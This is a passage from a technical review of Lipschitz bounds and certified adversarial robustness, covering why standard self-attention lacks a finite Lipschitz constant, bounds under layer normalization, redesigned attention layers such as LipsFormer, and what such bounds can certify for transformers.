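Smoothing can also provide l-infinity certificates by converting its l2 radii. An l2 radius of 1 on a CIFAR-10 image becomes an l-infinity radius of about 4.6 grey levels per colour value. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) cites work that achieved leading l-infinity results this way.

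### Segmentation and text

The speed of a Lipschitz certificate matters most when a network makes many predictions at once. Massena and colleagues tested a 1-Lipschitz segmentation network on street scenes of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and compared it with SegCertify, which applies smoothing to an unconstrained network.

| l2 radius | Method | Certified pixel accuracy | Evaluations per image | Time per image |
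|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz bound | 81.8% | 1 | about 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 83.1% | 80 | 62 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz bound | 77.3% | 1 | about 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 84.8% | 120 | 63 s |

With 60 evaluations, SegCertify certified only 53.5% at radius 0.1, so it takes roughly 600 times as long to match the Lipschitz network. With more evaluations it outperforms that network, and Massena and colleagues acknowledge that their networks can't match the best smoothing systems when computing time is plentiful. The radii are also tiny for images of this size. A change of length 0.1 spread evenly over the image alters each colour value by about 0.014 grey levels.

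The certificate was much weaker in a medical test, where the network marks polyps in images from inside the bowel. At radius 0.1, it guaranteed only that an attack would make the network miss at most 61% of the polyp pixels.

Text has no natural l2 distance, because a character can't change by a small amount. Brau and colleagues describe a method by Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) that uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. The method bounds each layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to an extension of this distance, then uses the margin to certify a number of edits in a single evaluation. Since edits come in whole numbers, a certified radius of 1.7 guarantees robustness to any single edit but not to two.

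## Does self-attention have a Lipschitz constant?

Standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs in any lp norm. It has one if the lengths of its input vectors are bounded, but in l2 that constant can grow with the square root of the number of vectors. Layer normalization bounds these lengths, though the resulting constant can still be very large.

A transformer represents a text or an image as a sequence of n vectors, called tokens, one for each word piece or image patch. One attention head processes the tokens x_1, ..., x_n as follows:

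1. It multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get a query Qx_i, a key Kx_i and a value Vx_i.
2. For each pair of tokens, it computes a score, which is the inner product of token i's query and token j's key, divided by √k, where k is the number of entries in a query.
3. For each token i, softmax turns the n scores into weights P_i1, ..., P_in that add up to 1.
4. The output for token i is the average of all the values with these weights.

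With A = KᵀQ/√k, the score is s_ij = x_jᵀAx_i and the output is

f_i = V · Σ_j P_ij x_j.

Moving a token changes both the vectors that attention averages and the weights it gives them. If the weights stayed fixed, attention would be linear and would have a finite Lipschitz constant. Softmax computes the weights from scores, and it has an l2 constant of 1/2 with respect to those scores. But each score is a product of two tokens, so doubling all the tokens quadruples every score. Like x², the scores have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so the composition rule gives no bound.

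### The Jacobian contains a variance

The Jacobian shows how steep attention can become. Move each token x_i by a tiny vector ε_i. The score s_ij then changes by

x_jᵀAε_i + ε_jᵀAx_i,

where the first part comes from the new query and the second from the new key. By the softmax Jacobian, each weight P_ij changes by P_ij times the amount by which the change in s_ij exceeds its weighted average over all j. Let m_i = Σ_j P_ij x_j be the average token under these weights. The output f_i then changes by V times the sum of three terms:

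- **Averaging term:** Σ_j P_ij ε_j. The tokens move while the weights stay fixed.
- **Query term:** C_i A ε_i, where C_i = Σ_j P_ij (x_j − m_i)(x_j − m_i)ᵀ. Token i's query changes, which shifts its weights.
- **Key term:** Σ_j P_ij (x_j − m_i)(ε_jᵀAx_i). The other tokens' keys, and token i's own key, change the same weights.

The matrix C_i is the covariance of the tokens when token j has probability P_ij. With one-dimensional tokens, it is their variance. If a token divides its attention between vectors that are far apart, a small change in its query changes the output a lot.

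Take three one-dimensional tokens (0, t, −t), with Q, K and V all equal to 1 and no scaling. All scores of the first token are zero, so its weights are 1/3 each and its output is 0. The tokens have a variance of 2t²/3 under these weights. The key term is zero because x_1 = 0, and the averaging term contributes 1/3. The derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is therefore

2t²/3 + 1/3.

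At t = 10 this is 67. The effect also occurs for finite changes. Moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 raises its weight on the token at 10 from 0.33 to 0.66 and moves its output from 0 to 5.76, about 58 times the change in the input.

Since t can be any number, the derivative has no upper limit. The induced norm of a matrix is at least as large as the absolute value of any of its entries, so the Jacobian's norm is also unbounded in every lp norm. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih make this argument in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* and prove the result for any number of tokens greater than one. They extend it to tokens with many entries and to layers with several heads, as long as the weight matrices are not zero, and show that adding biases to the queries and keys does not make the norm bounded. When they searched numerically for inputs with a large Jacobian norm, the norm kept growing.

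The steep region can be very narrow. Moving the first token in the example from 0 to 0.5 raises the weight it gives the token at 10 to 0.991 and reduces the derivative from 67 to 0.75. As t grows, the region in which the first token gives substantial weight to both t and −t shrinks in proportion to 1/t, while the change in its output across that region grows in proportion to t.

### Bounds for tokens of limited length

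*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that all existing upper bounds for standard attention require bounded inputs. Suppose that no token is longer than R, and let g = ‖A‖ · R², where ‖A‖ is the spectral norm of A. No score can then exceed g in absolute value. Let the total change in the tokens have an l2 length of 1, so that the squared lengths of all the ε_i add up to 1. Each of the three terms has a simple bound:

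- Each output's averaging term has a squared length of at most Σ_j P_ij‖ε_j‖². Adding this up over n outputs gives at most n, so the averaging terms have a total length of at most √n.
- The covariance matrix of vectors no longer than R has a spectral norm of at most R². The query terms therefore have a total length of at most g.
- By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (Hölder's inequality for p = 2), each key term is at most g times the square root of Σ_j P_ij‖ε_j‖². The key terms have a total length of at most g√n.

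The l2 constant of one head is therefore at most ‖V‖ · (√n + g + g√n). Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, use the same three estimates but combine them less tightly. Their published bound is

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(g²(4n + 1) + n).

Their proof supports n + 1 in place of 4n + 1. Yudin and colleagues prove a simpler bound of √n · ‖V‖ · (1 + 2g). For n = 100 and g = ‖V‖ = 1, the published bound is 38.8, the simpler one is 30 and the direct sum is 21. All three grow with the square root of the sequence length and, for long tokens, with the square of R.

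The earlier rule for concatenated outputs applies to multiple heads, so twelve heads with the same Lipschitz constant multiply it by at most √12 ≈ 3.5. The matrix that maps the concatenated outputs back to the full token size then multiplies this bound by its spectral norm.

### Why the square root of n is unavoidable in l2

The Lipschitz constant of attention itself grows with n, not just the proved bounds. Suppose one token attracts nearly all the attention of the others. If this token moves by d, each of the other n − 1 outputs also moves by about d, so the l2 norm of the total output change is about √(n − 1) · d.

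This case can occur even with one-dimensional tokens. Suppose one token is at 10 and a hundred are at 5, again with unit weights. Each token at 5 has a score of 50 for the token at 10 and 25 for each of the others, so softmax puts almost all its weight on the token at 10. Moving that token by 0.01 moves all 101 outputs by about 0.01 each, for a ratio of about 10.

Castin and colleagues turn this construction into a lower bound. For V equal to the identity matrix, and tokens of length up to R, the constant is at least

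√(n − 1) / (1 + (n − 1) · exp(−2R²γ)),

where γ depends on the eigenvalues of A. As long as n is at most 1 + exp(2R²γ), this is at least half of √(n − 1). For pretrained BERT and GPT-2 on real text, they estimate that R²γ is between about 100 and 1,000. Even at 100, the condition holds for sequences of up to 10⁸⁶ tokens.

For a fixed R, the constant does stop growing eventually. Another bound, which Castin and colleagues derive by treating the tokens as a probability distribution, does not depend on n:

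‖V‖ · (1 + 3g) · exp(2g).

With g = 1 and ‖V‖ = 1, this bound is about 30, which is smaller than their √n bound for sequences longer than about 60 tokens. With g = 100, it is about 2 × 10⁸⁹. They also prove that any bound that holds for every n must grow exponentially in R². The worst inputs have one token at one point and an enormous number of tokens at another.

The growth with √n depends on measuring changes in l2. If we instead measure a change by how far the most-changed token moves, averaging cannot enlarge it, and the same estimates give a constant of at most ‖V‖ · (1 + 2g) for every n. This measure suits an attacker who may move every token by a limited amount, while l2 limits the total change across all tokens. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) also proves a bound that does not contain n, for a version of attention that divides the scores by k instead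 of √k. The bound is the larger of 1 and ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖), where the norms are those of the values, queries and keys. It equals 1 when all three norms are 1, but grows with the square of their size when they are larger.

### Very long tokens and masked attention

For most inputs, lengthening the tokens does not make attention ever steeper, as it does in the example with tokens (0, t, −t). Castin and colleagues multiply all the tokens by a growing factor R, which keeps their directions and relative lengths fixed. As R grows, softmax puts nearly all of a token's weight on a single token, unless its two highest scores are exactly tied. The covariance then shrinks exponentially in R², much faster than R² grows. Only the averaging term remains, so the local constant approaches a value of at most ‖V‖ · √n.

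The exceptions, such as (0, t, −t), have probability zero if the tokens come from a continuous distribution. But the result does not give a bound for a whole region. The closer an input is to a tie, the larger R must be before the limit becomes accurate, so at any given R there are inputs near a tie where attention is still steep. A certificate has to cover those inputs if a permitted perturbation can reach them.

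Language models that generate text use masked attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Castin and colleagues prove the same kinds of bounds for this version, with n + 1 in place of 4n + 1 in the √n bound. Masking does not improve the growth rate, because all later tokens can still attend to the first one.

### Measurements on BERT and GPT-2

Ordinary text rarely comes close to the worst case. Castin and colleagues measured local l2 constants in BERT (whose tokens attend to the whole passage), a masked version of BERT, and GPT-2. They cut *Alice in Wonderland* and a set of news articles into passages, ten for each even length from 2 to 100 tokens. For each passage, they recorded the vectors entering a chosen attention layer and used power iteration to estimate the spectral norm of the layer's Jacobian, which has 76,800 columns at 100 tokens.

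In both versions of BERT and in a GPT-2 with random weights, the local constant grew roughly as n^(1/4). At that rate, increasing the input from 10 to 100 tokens multiplies the constant by 1.8, compared with 3.2 for √n growth. The measurements stop at 100 tokens, so they don't show whether the rate holds for the much longer inputs that current models accept.

To test the worst case, they first tried to increase the local constant by gradient ascent, but this worked poorly. They then built inputs from their lower bound, with one token at one point and all the others at another, and the constant grew as √n. For the two BERT models, these tokens were about as long as those from real text, with R equal to 15.5 and 21.5. For the random GPT-2, the growth appeared only with tokens of length 100, while its tokens from real text had a length of about 27.7, so the experiment does not show that the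 worst-case rate occurs at realistic token lengths for that model.

In pretrained GPT-2, by contrast, the local constant on real text could grow even faster than √n. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes a fixed R. Castin and colleagues found that the average token length in this model changes with passage length, which they attribute to the learned vectors that encode each token's position.

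All these measurements are local constants at single inputs, so one can't calculate a certified radius from them.

### A bound that uses the attention weights

The bounds based on n and R are the same for all inputs of a given size, so they can't distinguish a token that is undecided from one that attends almost entirely to a single other token. Yudin and colleagues include the attention weights. They prove that the local l2 constant of one head is at most

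‖V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2 · ‖X‖² · ‖A‖ · max_i ‖J_i‖).

Here P is the matrix of attention weights, X is the matrix whose rows are the tokens, J_i is the Jacobian of softmax at row i of P, and all norms are spectral norms. The term ‖P‖ bounds the averaging effect. The other term comes from tracing a change in the tokens through three steps: the scores change by at most ‖X‖ · ‖A‖ times as much, softmax multiplies this by at most ‖J_i‖, and multiplying by the tokens adds another factor of ‖X‖. The factor of 2 appears because each token affects the scores both as a query and as a key.

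If every token attends to only one token, each ‖J_i‖ is zero and only the ‖P‖ term remains, and ‖P‖ is at most √n. If every token spreads its attention evenly, ‖P‖ is 1 and each ‖J_i‖ is 1/n. Since ‖X‖² is at most nR², the factor n cancels, and the bound is at most ‖V‖ · (1 + 2g) for any sequence length. Between these extremes, the bound can grow in proportion to n, because a single token that divides its attention equally between two others makes the largest ‖J_i‖ equal to 1/2. In the worst case, the bound is therefore looser than the √n bound.

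The table compares the bounds for the earlier example with t = 10 and for the same tokens with the first one moved to 0.5.

| l2 constant or bound | Tokens (0, 10, −10) | Tokens (0.5, 10, −10) |
|---|---|---|
| Castin and colleagues, as published | 624 | 624 |
| Yudin and colleagues, from n and R | 348 | 348 |
| Direct sum of the three estimates | 275 | 275 |
| Yudin and colleagues, from the attention weights | 134 | 8.2 |
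| True local constant | 67 | 1.5 |

The bounds in the first three rows depend only on the number of tokens and their maximum length, so they don't change. The weight-based bound falls from 134 to 8.2 as the first token's attention becomes concentrated, although it is still 2 to 5 times the true value. A certificate for the second input that covers movements of up to 0.5 in the first token would still need a Lipschitz constant of at least 67, because the steep point lies within that distance.

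Yudin and colleagues compared the bounds for the image transformer ViT-L on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with 196 tokens per image. Their weight-based bound was the tightest across the model's heads and layers. It was also lower than earlier bounds for the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL-4B, a model for images and text, with about 1,500 tokens per image. They did not calculate the true constants for Qwen3-VL-4B because that would have taken too much computation, so the second test shows which bound is smaller but not how close any of them is to the true constant.

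Yudin and colleagues' comparison includes an earlier bound from Specformer, a 2024 method for training robust image transformers. As they state it, the bound is proportional to n(n + 1) and to the sum of the squared token lengths. This version can't be correct for very short tokens, because it approaches zero as the token lengths do, while the averaging term keeps the true constant at ‖V‖ or above.

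### Training attention to be less sensitive

Given the weight-based bound, one way to reduce the local constant during training is to penalise attention that is split among a few tokens. Yudin and colleagues do this with a penalty called JaSMin. For each row of attention weights, it computes their upper bound on the softmax constant, m(1 − m + r), where m is the largest weight and r the second largest. It then takes the logarithm of the largest value in each head, sums these logarithms over all heads and layers, and adds a multiple of the total to the training loss.

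This pushes every token towards one of two patterns. If the upper bound is at most 0.1, for example, the largest weight is either below 0.113, so the token spreads its attention over at least nine tokens, or above 0.887, so it gives most of its attention to one. A second version of the penalty divides the expression by the same expression for the k-th and (k + 1)-th largest weights. This version favours attention spread evenly over at least k tokens.

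They fine-tuned a pretrained image transformer, ViT-B, on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The attacks in the table may change every colour value by up to the stated amount. PGD is a gradient-based attack, run here for 4 steps, and AutoAttack is a stronger attack that combines several methods. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD, 4/255 | Under AutoAttack, 2/255 |
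|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.05% | 13.11% | 2.10% |
| Specformer, all three matrices | 90.06% | 12.61% | 3.05% |
| JaSMin, first version | 88.83% | 18.90% | 3.62% |
| JaSMin, k = 10, weaker penalty | 91.08% | 15.47% | 2.45% |

JaSMin also lowered the spectral norms of the whole model's Jacobian at the test images, measured without the layer that turns image patches into tokens. Specformer, which penalises the largest singular values of the weight matrices, hardly changed their average.

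The gain in robustness is small. Under AutoAttack, the best model in the table still misclassifies more than 96% of the images, and the larger gains appear under a weak four-step attack. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 6.9% to 12.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 98.0% to 96.4%. On CIFAR-10, the best JaSMin and Specformer settings both reached 4.4% under AutoAttack, and Specformer lost less clean accuracy. These figures are not certified accuracies, because the penalty does not guarantee a bound around the test images.

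The penalty can also slow learning. Yudin and colleagues prove that the gradients for the query and key matrices shrink as attention becomes very concentrated or very even, the two patterns JaSMin rewards. In their experiments, the gradients did not vanish at moderate penalty strengths, but a much stronger penalty led to poor classification. The second version of the penalty does not work directly with masked attention, because the first k − 1 tokens of a sequence have fewer than k tokens to attend to.

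### What layer normalization changes

Most transformers apply layer normalization before attention, which limits the length of each token vector. With learned scales of 1 and no learned shift, a normalized token vector with 768 entries has length at most √768 ≈ 27.7, whatever the earlier layers do. One of Kim and colleagues' objections to relying on bounded inputs is that each layer would receive inputs from a different range that depends on the layers before it. Layer normalization answers this objection because the bound R then depends only on the learned scales and shifts.

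Layer normalization with a positive ε also has a finite Lipschitz constant, which is 1/√ε before the learned scale is applied. So, by the composition rule, normalization followed by attention has a finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs of a given length n. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) uses this kind of argument, layer by layer, to show that a transformer's text representation is Lipschitz.

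Kim and colleagues' other objection, that a finite constant may be too large to be useful, still applies. With R² = 768 and ‖A‖ = ‖V‖ = 1, adding the three estimates directly gives about 8,460 for 100 tokens. Multiplying by 316, the constant of layer normalization for ε = 0.00001, gives about 2.7 million for a single head.

These bounds are large partly because they are loose, but the true constant is also large. Consider three tokens with 768 entries each, all with mean 0 and variance 1, so that normalization leaves them almost unchanged. The second and third are opposites, and the first is at right angles to both. Let V be the identity matrix, and let A have norm 1 and respond only to the direction of the second token. The first token's scores are then all zero, so it attends equally to all three tokens, as in the one-dimensional example. If it moves slightly towards the second token, its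 output moves 2 · 768/3 + 1/3 ≈ 512 times as far. Normalization fixes the tokens' lengths but still lets them point in opposite directions, and the covariance depends on how far apart the tokens are.

Normalization makes the problem worse if all entries of the first token are equal. It maps this token to zero, so the scores are still zero, but it also multiplies a small change in the token by 316. The overall factor becomes about 162,000, and without ε it would be unbounded.

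Castin and colleagues point out that RMSNorm's scale can be absorbed into the weight matrices, so that every token can be treated as having length 1. Their bound with R = 1 then covers only the attention step, although they suggest it covers normalization as well. A bound for both steps must also include the factor by which normalization enlarges small changes when it scales a short vector up to length 1.

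A smaller scale reduces the steepness only if the weights do not grow to compensate. With tokens of length 1 instead of 27.7, the factor of 512 in the example falls to 1. But multiplying A by 768 restores the original scores, and multiplying V by 27.7 restores the original outputs, so training could undo the change by enlarging these matrices.

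## Can attention be redesigned to have a useful bound?

Ordinary self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, but several redesigned attention layers do. A network can train stably even if its proved bound is enormous, whereas a certified radius is inversely proportional to the bound. So far the redesigns have helped more with training than with certification. One language model has a proved bound of 10 but predicts far fewer words correctly than an ordinary model of its kind, and its designers could match the ordinary model only by letting the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴.

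### Scores based on distance

Ordinary attention scores a pair of tokens by the inner product of a query and a key. L2 attention, which Kim and colleagues proposed in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, uses their squared distance instead:

s_ij = −‖Qx_i − Kx_j‖² / √k,

where k is the number of entries in a query. Expanding the square gives twice the inner product minus the squared lengths of the query and the key. The query's length is the same for every j, so it cancels in softmax. L2 attention is therefore ordinary attention with doubled scores and a penalty on long keys.

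This layer has a finite Lipschitz constant if Q and K are equal, but not in general. When they are equal, a token's score for itself is zero, the highest possible, and the weight of any other token falls exponentially with its squared distance. In the earlier example with tokens (0, t, −t) and unit weights, the derivative of the first output with respect to the first token never exceeds about 1.65, compared with 67 at t = 10 for ordinary attention.

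If Q is 1 and K is 2, a token at 4t has the query 4t. Tokens at t and 3t have the keys 2t and 6t, both 2t away from that query, while the first token's own key, 8t, is further away. The first token splits its attention evenly between the other two, which can be arbitrarily far apart, so the variance again has no limit.

Even with equal matrices, the constant grows with the number of tokens n, because many distant tokens can together attract as much weight as the token itself. If n − 1 tokens all lie at distance r, this happens when (n − 1) · exp(−r²) = 1, so r² is ln(n − 1) and the variance is ln(n − 1)/4. The upper bounds that Kim and colleagues prove grow at about the same rate in l-infinity. Apart from the norms of the weight matrices, they are

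- 4φ⁻¹(n − 1) + 1/√k in l-infinity, and
- √(n/k) · (4φ⁻¹(n − 1) + 1) in l2,

where φ(x) = x · exp(x + 1), so φ⁻¹ grows slightly more slowly than a logarithm. The table gives the values for one head with k = 64 and weight norms of 1.

| Tokens | l-infinity bound | l2 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.6 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 17.8 | 74 |
| 10,000 | 25.6 | 331 |

Kim and colleagues wanted a finite bound to build invertible networks. A residual block x + f(x) is invertible if f has a Lipschitz constant below 1, and dividing f by slightly more than its bound guarantees this. Ordinary attention has no finite bound, so it can't be rescaled this way. They used their bounded, rescaled attention layer in a character-level language model.

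### Rescaled scores and cosine attention

A smaller change keeps the inner products and rescales the scores during training. Brau and colleagues attribute it to a 2021 paper by Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux. The tokens (0, t, −t) show why rescaling can work. Dividing every score by t² changes the derivative from 2t²/3 + 1/3 to 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 for any nonzero t.

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, limit the scores by normalizing each query, key and value separately. For example, the query becomes

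q_i = Qx_i / √(‖Qx_i‖² + ε),

which is always shorter than 1. Softmax then computes the weights P_ij from the scores τ · q_iᵀk_j, and the output for token i is ν · Σ_j P_ij v_j. The numbers τ and ν can be fixed or learned. Because a score is now τ times a cosine, or slightly less, this layer is called scaled cosine similarity attention. All its scores lie between −τ and τ, however long the tokens are. As in layer normalization, a positive ε is essential, because the normalization step can enlarge a small change by up to 1/√ε.

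The published l2 bound for one head is

(ν/√ε) · [2n(n − 1)τ‖K‖ + 2(n − 1)τ‖Q‖ + 2n‖V‖].

The softmax constant appears in the terms for K and Q because changes in the keys and queries affect the output only through the attention weights. It does not appear in the term for the values, V. As Nair points out, Qi and colleagues used (n − 1)/n for this constant. This is the largest possible sum of the eigenvalues of the softmax Jacobian, so it is a valid upper bound on the largest eigenvalue, but for long sequences it is almost twice the true constant of 1/2.

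To see the effect, write 2n(n − 1) as 2n² · (n − 1)/n and 2(n − 1) as 2n · (n − 1)/n, then replace (n − 1)/n with 1/2. This gives Nair's bound:

(ν/√ε) · [n²τ‖K‖ + nτ‖Q‖ + 2n‖V‖].

For 100 tokens, weight norms of 1 and τ = 12 (the value Qi and colleagues used), the bracket falls from about 240,000 to 121,400, of which the n² term accounts for 120,000. A better constant for softmax can halve this term, but the term still grows with the square of the number of tokens.

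The n² comes from the proof and not from the layer. The three estimates that the previous section used for ordinary attention apply here too, and the normalized vectors are all shorter than 1. Adding the estimates gives the bracket

τ√n · ‖K‖ + τ‖Q‖ + √n · ‖V‖,

which is 142 in the same example, about 850 times smaller. The factor 1/√ε is still there, however. With ε = 0.00001 and ν = 1, the bound for one head is about 45,000.

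### From one layer to the whole network

A transformer also contains normalization layers and residual connections, and LipsFormer changes both. CenterNorm, its replacement for layer normalization, subtracts the mean of a token's D entries and multiplies the result by D/(D − 1). It does not divide by the standard deviation, so its l2 Lipschitz constant is D/(D − 1), or 1.0013 for 768 entries.

Each residual block computes x + αf(x) with a small α. If the network has M blocks, with α = 1/M and the Lipschitz constant of every f at most κ, each block has a constant of at most 1 + κ/M. The product of these bounds is (1 + κ/M)^M, which never exceeds exp(κ), however many blocks the network has.

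But κ is now in the exponent. The network's bound is 2.7 for κ = 1 and about 22,000 for κ = 10. For κ = 45,000, the bound derived above for a single attention head, the network's bound would be about 10^19,500.

Qi and colleagues guarantee the bound only at the start of training, when the spectral norms of the convolutions and feed-forward layers are 1 and α has its initial value. They suggest keeping the learned scales within fixed limits to preserve a bound later. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) reports that the official LipsFormer code may set ε to zero when it normalizes queries and keys, in which case the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant.

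### What a finite bound does for training

A bound of this size is useless for certification, but Qi and colleagues designed LipsFormer for stable training. Transformers are prone to exploding values early in training, and researchers usually prevent this with warmup, which starts with a very low learning rate and gradually raises it. LipsFormer trained on ImageNet without warmup. Its smallest version based on CSwin, an existing image transformer, reached 83.5% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for the original CSwin of similar size.

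They also changed one part at a time in shorter runs without warmup, in which the full model reached 81.6%.

| Change to the small model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.6% |
| Ordinary attention | Diverged |
| L2 attention | 81.3% |
| Layer normalization instead of CenterNorm | Did not converge |
| No normalization | 80.3% |
| Residual weight α starts at 0.4 instead of 0.2 | Diverged |
| No convolution blocks | 80.7% |

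These runs show that ordinary attention fails in this network, which has neither layer normalization nor warmup. They don't show that attention needs a finite Lipschitz constant to train well, since ordinary transformers train successfully with both. LipsFormer's higher final accuracy could also be due to the convolution blocks it adds. Removing them lowered accuracy by 0.9 points in the short runs, more than LipsFormer's 0.8-point lead over CSwin. Brau and colleagues regard it as an open question whether a network needs the Lipschitz property to train well.

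### Keeping the bound throughout training

Newhouse and colleagues enforce a bound at every training step. Their design removes layer normalization and makes each block 1-Lipschitz as long as no weight norm or token size exceeds 1:

- Attention divides the scores by k instead of √k. It also multiplies its output by 1/3, because one token supplies a query, a key and a value, and the effects of changing all three add up.
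- The activation function is GELU divided by its maximum slope, 1.129.
- A residual connection computes (1 − α)x + α · block(x), where α is one divided by the number of residual connections. If the block is 1-Lipschitz, this weighted average is too.

After each update, the program reduces any weight norm above a chosen limit σ_max. It can divide the whole matrix by a suitable factor, but this also shrinks the small singular values. A method called spectral soft cap mainly reduces the large ones. It replaces each singular value x by x − ax³, then replaces the result y by y + ay³. With a = 0.1, a singular value of 1 becomes 0.973, while one of 0.1 stays at 0.1 to six decimal places. The program can apply these polynomials directly to the matrix, without computing its singular values.

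The choice of optimiser also affects the bound. Muon, a recent alternative to the Adam family, makes updates whose spectral norm is at most the learning rate η. If weight decay also multiplies the matrix by 1 − λη at each step, a norm of w becomes at most w(1 − λη) + η, which is no larger than w once w reaches 1/λ. The norm therefore has a strict limit, which is 10 for λ = 0.1. Adam's updates have no such known limit. In 2,400 training runs on small networks, Muon gave both lower losses and lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW, the common version of Adam with weight decay.

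A transformer with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% validation accuracy on Shakespeare's text. Its loss was 1.29, against 1.47 for a published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. They then trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text, which is much harder to predict.

| Model | σ_max | Proved bound | Validation accuracy | Largest activation |
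|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | None | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer design | None | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 61 |
| Enforced, spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Enforced, spectral soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Enforced, spectral normalization | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

The last model also needed four times as much training text as the others. The bound rises so steeply because weight norms above 1 let the tokens grow from layer to layer, and attention's Lipschitz constant grows with the square of the tokens' size. These increases multiply across the layers.

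The model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ still trained stably without layer normalization or the other usual aids, while the same design without weight limits diverged. Limiting the weights seems to matter more for stability than the size of the global bound. The activations were far smaller than in the baseline, which Newhouse and colleagues take as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case. But small activations don't prove low sensitivity, so they can't replace the bound in a certificate.

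The published formula for the bound wrongly divides the constant of each feed-forward block by 1.129, although the rescaled GELU already has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The division is correct for bounding the size of the activations, because GELU never increases a number's absolute value, but not for bounding the Lipschitz constant. If all weight norms are 1, correcting the formula raises the bound for the whole network by about 6%.

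### What a bound of 10 would certify

These bounds use an unusual norm, the root mean square (RMS) of a vector's entries, taken for the token that changes most. The RMS is the l2 length divided by the square root of the number of entries, so the factor for converting a bound to l2 depends on how many inputs and outputs the network has.

Newhouse and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers without attention, both about 45% accurate on unaltered images. Their RMS bounds were 15.2 and 7,619. For a classifier with 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, the l2 constant is √(10/3,072), or 0.057, times the RMS constant, so the l2 bounds were about 0.87 and 435. Under attack, the accuracy of the network with the lower bound fell more slowly.

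For a language model, the conversion weakens the certificate. Suppose the model chooses among 50,000 possible next tokens. A change with an RMS of 1 in their scores has an l2 length of √50,000 ≈ 224, and all of it can fall on the two leading scores. With a bound of 10 and a margin of 10, the certified radius is 10/(√2 · 224 · 10) ≈ 0.003. The input token vectors have an RMS of up to 1, and two unrelated vectors of that size are about 1.4 apart, so the certificate would not cover replacing even one token. With a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and the same margin, the radius would be about 10⁻²⁶⁵.

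### Attention as a gradient step

Furuya and colleagues take a different route to a bound of 1, by subtracting the attention output from the token instead of adding it. In Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, the layer is

x − η · Σ_j P_j Ay_j,

where x is the token being updated, the y_j are the tokens it attends to (the context), and softmax computes the weights P_j from the scores xᵀAy_j. The matrix A also serves as the value matrix, so the sum is the gradient of the log-sum-exp of the scores, and the layer takes one step of gradient descent on that function.

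For a fixed context, the Jacobian with respect to x is I − ηC, where C is the covariance matrix of the vectors Ay_j under the weights P_j. A similar covariance makes ordinary attention steep, but this layer subtracts it, as the CPL layer does with its residual term. If no Ay_j is longer than B and η is at most 2/B², the eigenvalues of ηC lie between 0 and 2, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz in x. For example, if a token at 0 attends to 0, t and −t, with A = 1 and η = 2/t², the derivative is 1 − 4/3 = −1/3 for every t.

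The bound of 1 applies only if the context stays fixed. In self-attention every token is also part of the context, so an attacker who changes an image changes both the tokens and their context. Furuya and colleagues prove a finite constant for changes to the context, measured by the Wasserstein-1 distance. This is the average distance the context tokens must move to turn one context into the other. The constant depends on the allowed inputs and the number of layers. It can grow exponentially with the size of the scores, because one token among very many can receive far more than an equal share of the attention.

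They also prove that networks of this kind can approximate any target function that is 1-Lipschitz in x and has a given finite constant in the context. The result holds for any number of tokens, under these assumptions:

- The inputs come from a closed and bounded set.
- The target has a single output, whereas most classifiers have several.
- The step size η in each layer respects the limit for the tokens that can reach that layer.
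- The network as a whole meets the same two Lipschitz conditions as the target. This has to be an extra condition, because the linear maps at the start and end of the network have no norm limits of their own.

The theorem therefore shows that this restricted form of attention need not rule out such functions, but not that training will find a good approximation or that the resulting margins will be large enough to certify anything useful.

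### Can transformers match convolutional networks?

In October 2026, Brau and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training.

Furuya and colleagues cite several papers, mostly on images, that use Lipschitz control to certify transformers. One of them, *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention*, is the source of the incorrect softmax value of 1/4. The judgement therefore concerns the size of the certified radii, not whether certificates are possible.

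The judgement must also be limited to certificates based on the network's own Lipschitz constant. Randomized smoothing needs no Lipschitz constant for attention, and the denoising system described earlier, which uses an image transformer as its classifier, certifies more than twice the share of ImageNet images that LipNeXt does at an l2 radius of 1.

To get certificates of that kind, some designers leave attention out. LipShiFT, a 2025 image model, replaces it with shifts like those in LipNeXt. A shift has a Lipschitz constant of 1 for any number of tokens, but unlike attention, it moves information in the same way for every image. Good results from such a network therefore aren't evidence that attention can be certified.

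### Certificates for an inner layer

Another way around attention is to certify only the layers after it. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on two binary text classification tasks. It changes only the last layer before the classification layer to correct the model's errors, and every corrected sentence then has a margin of at least 1.

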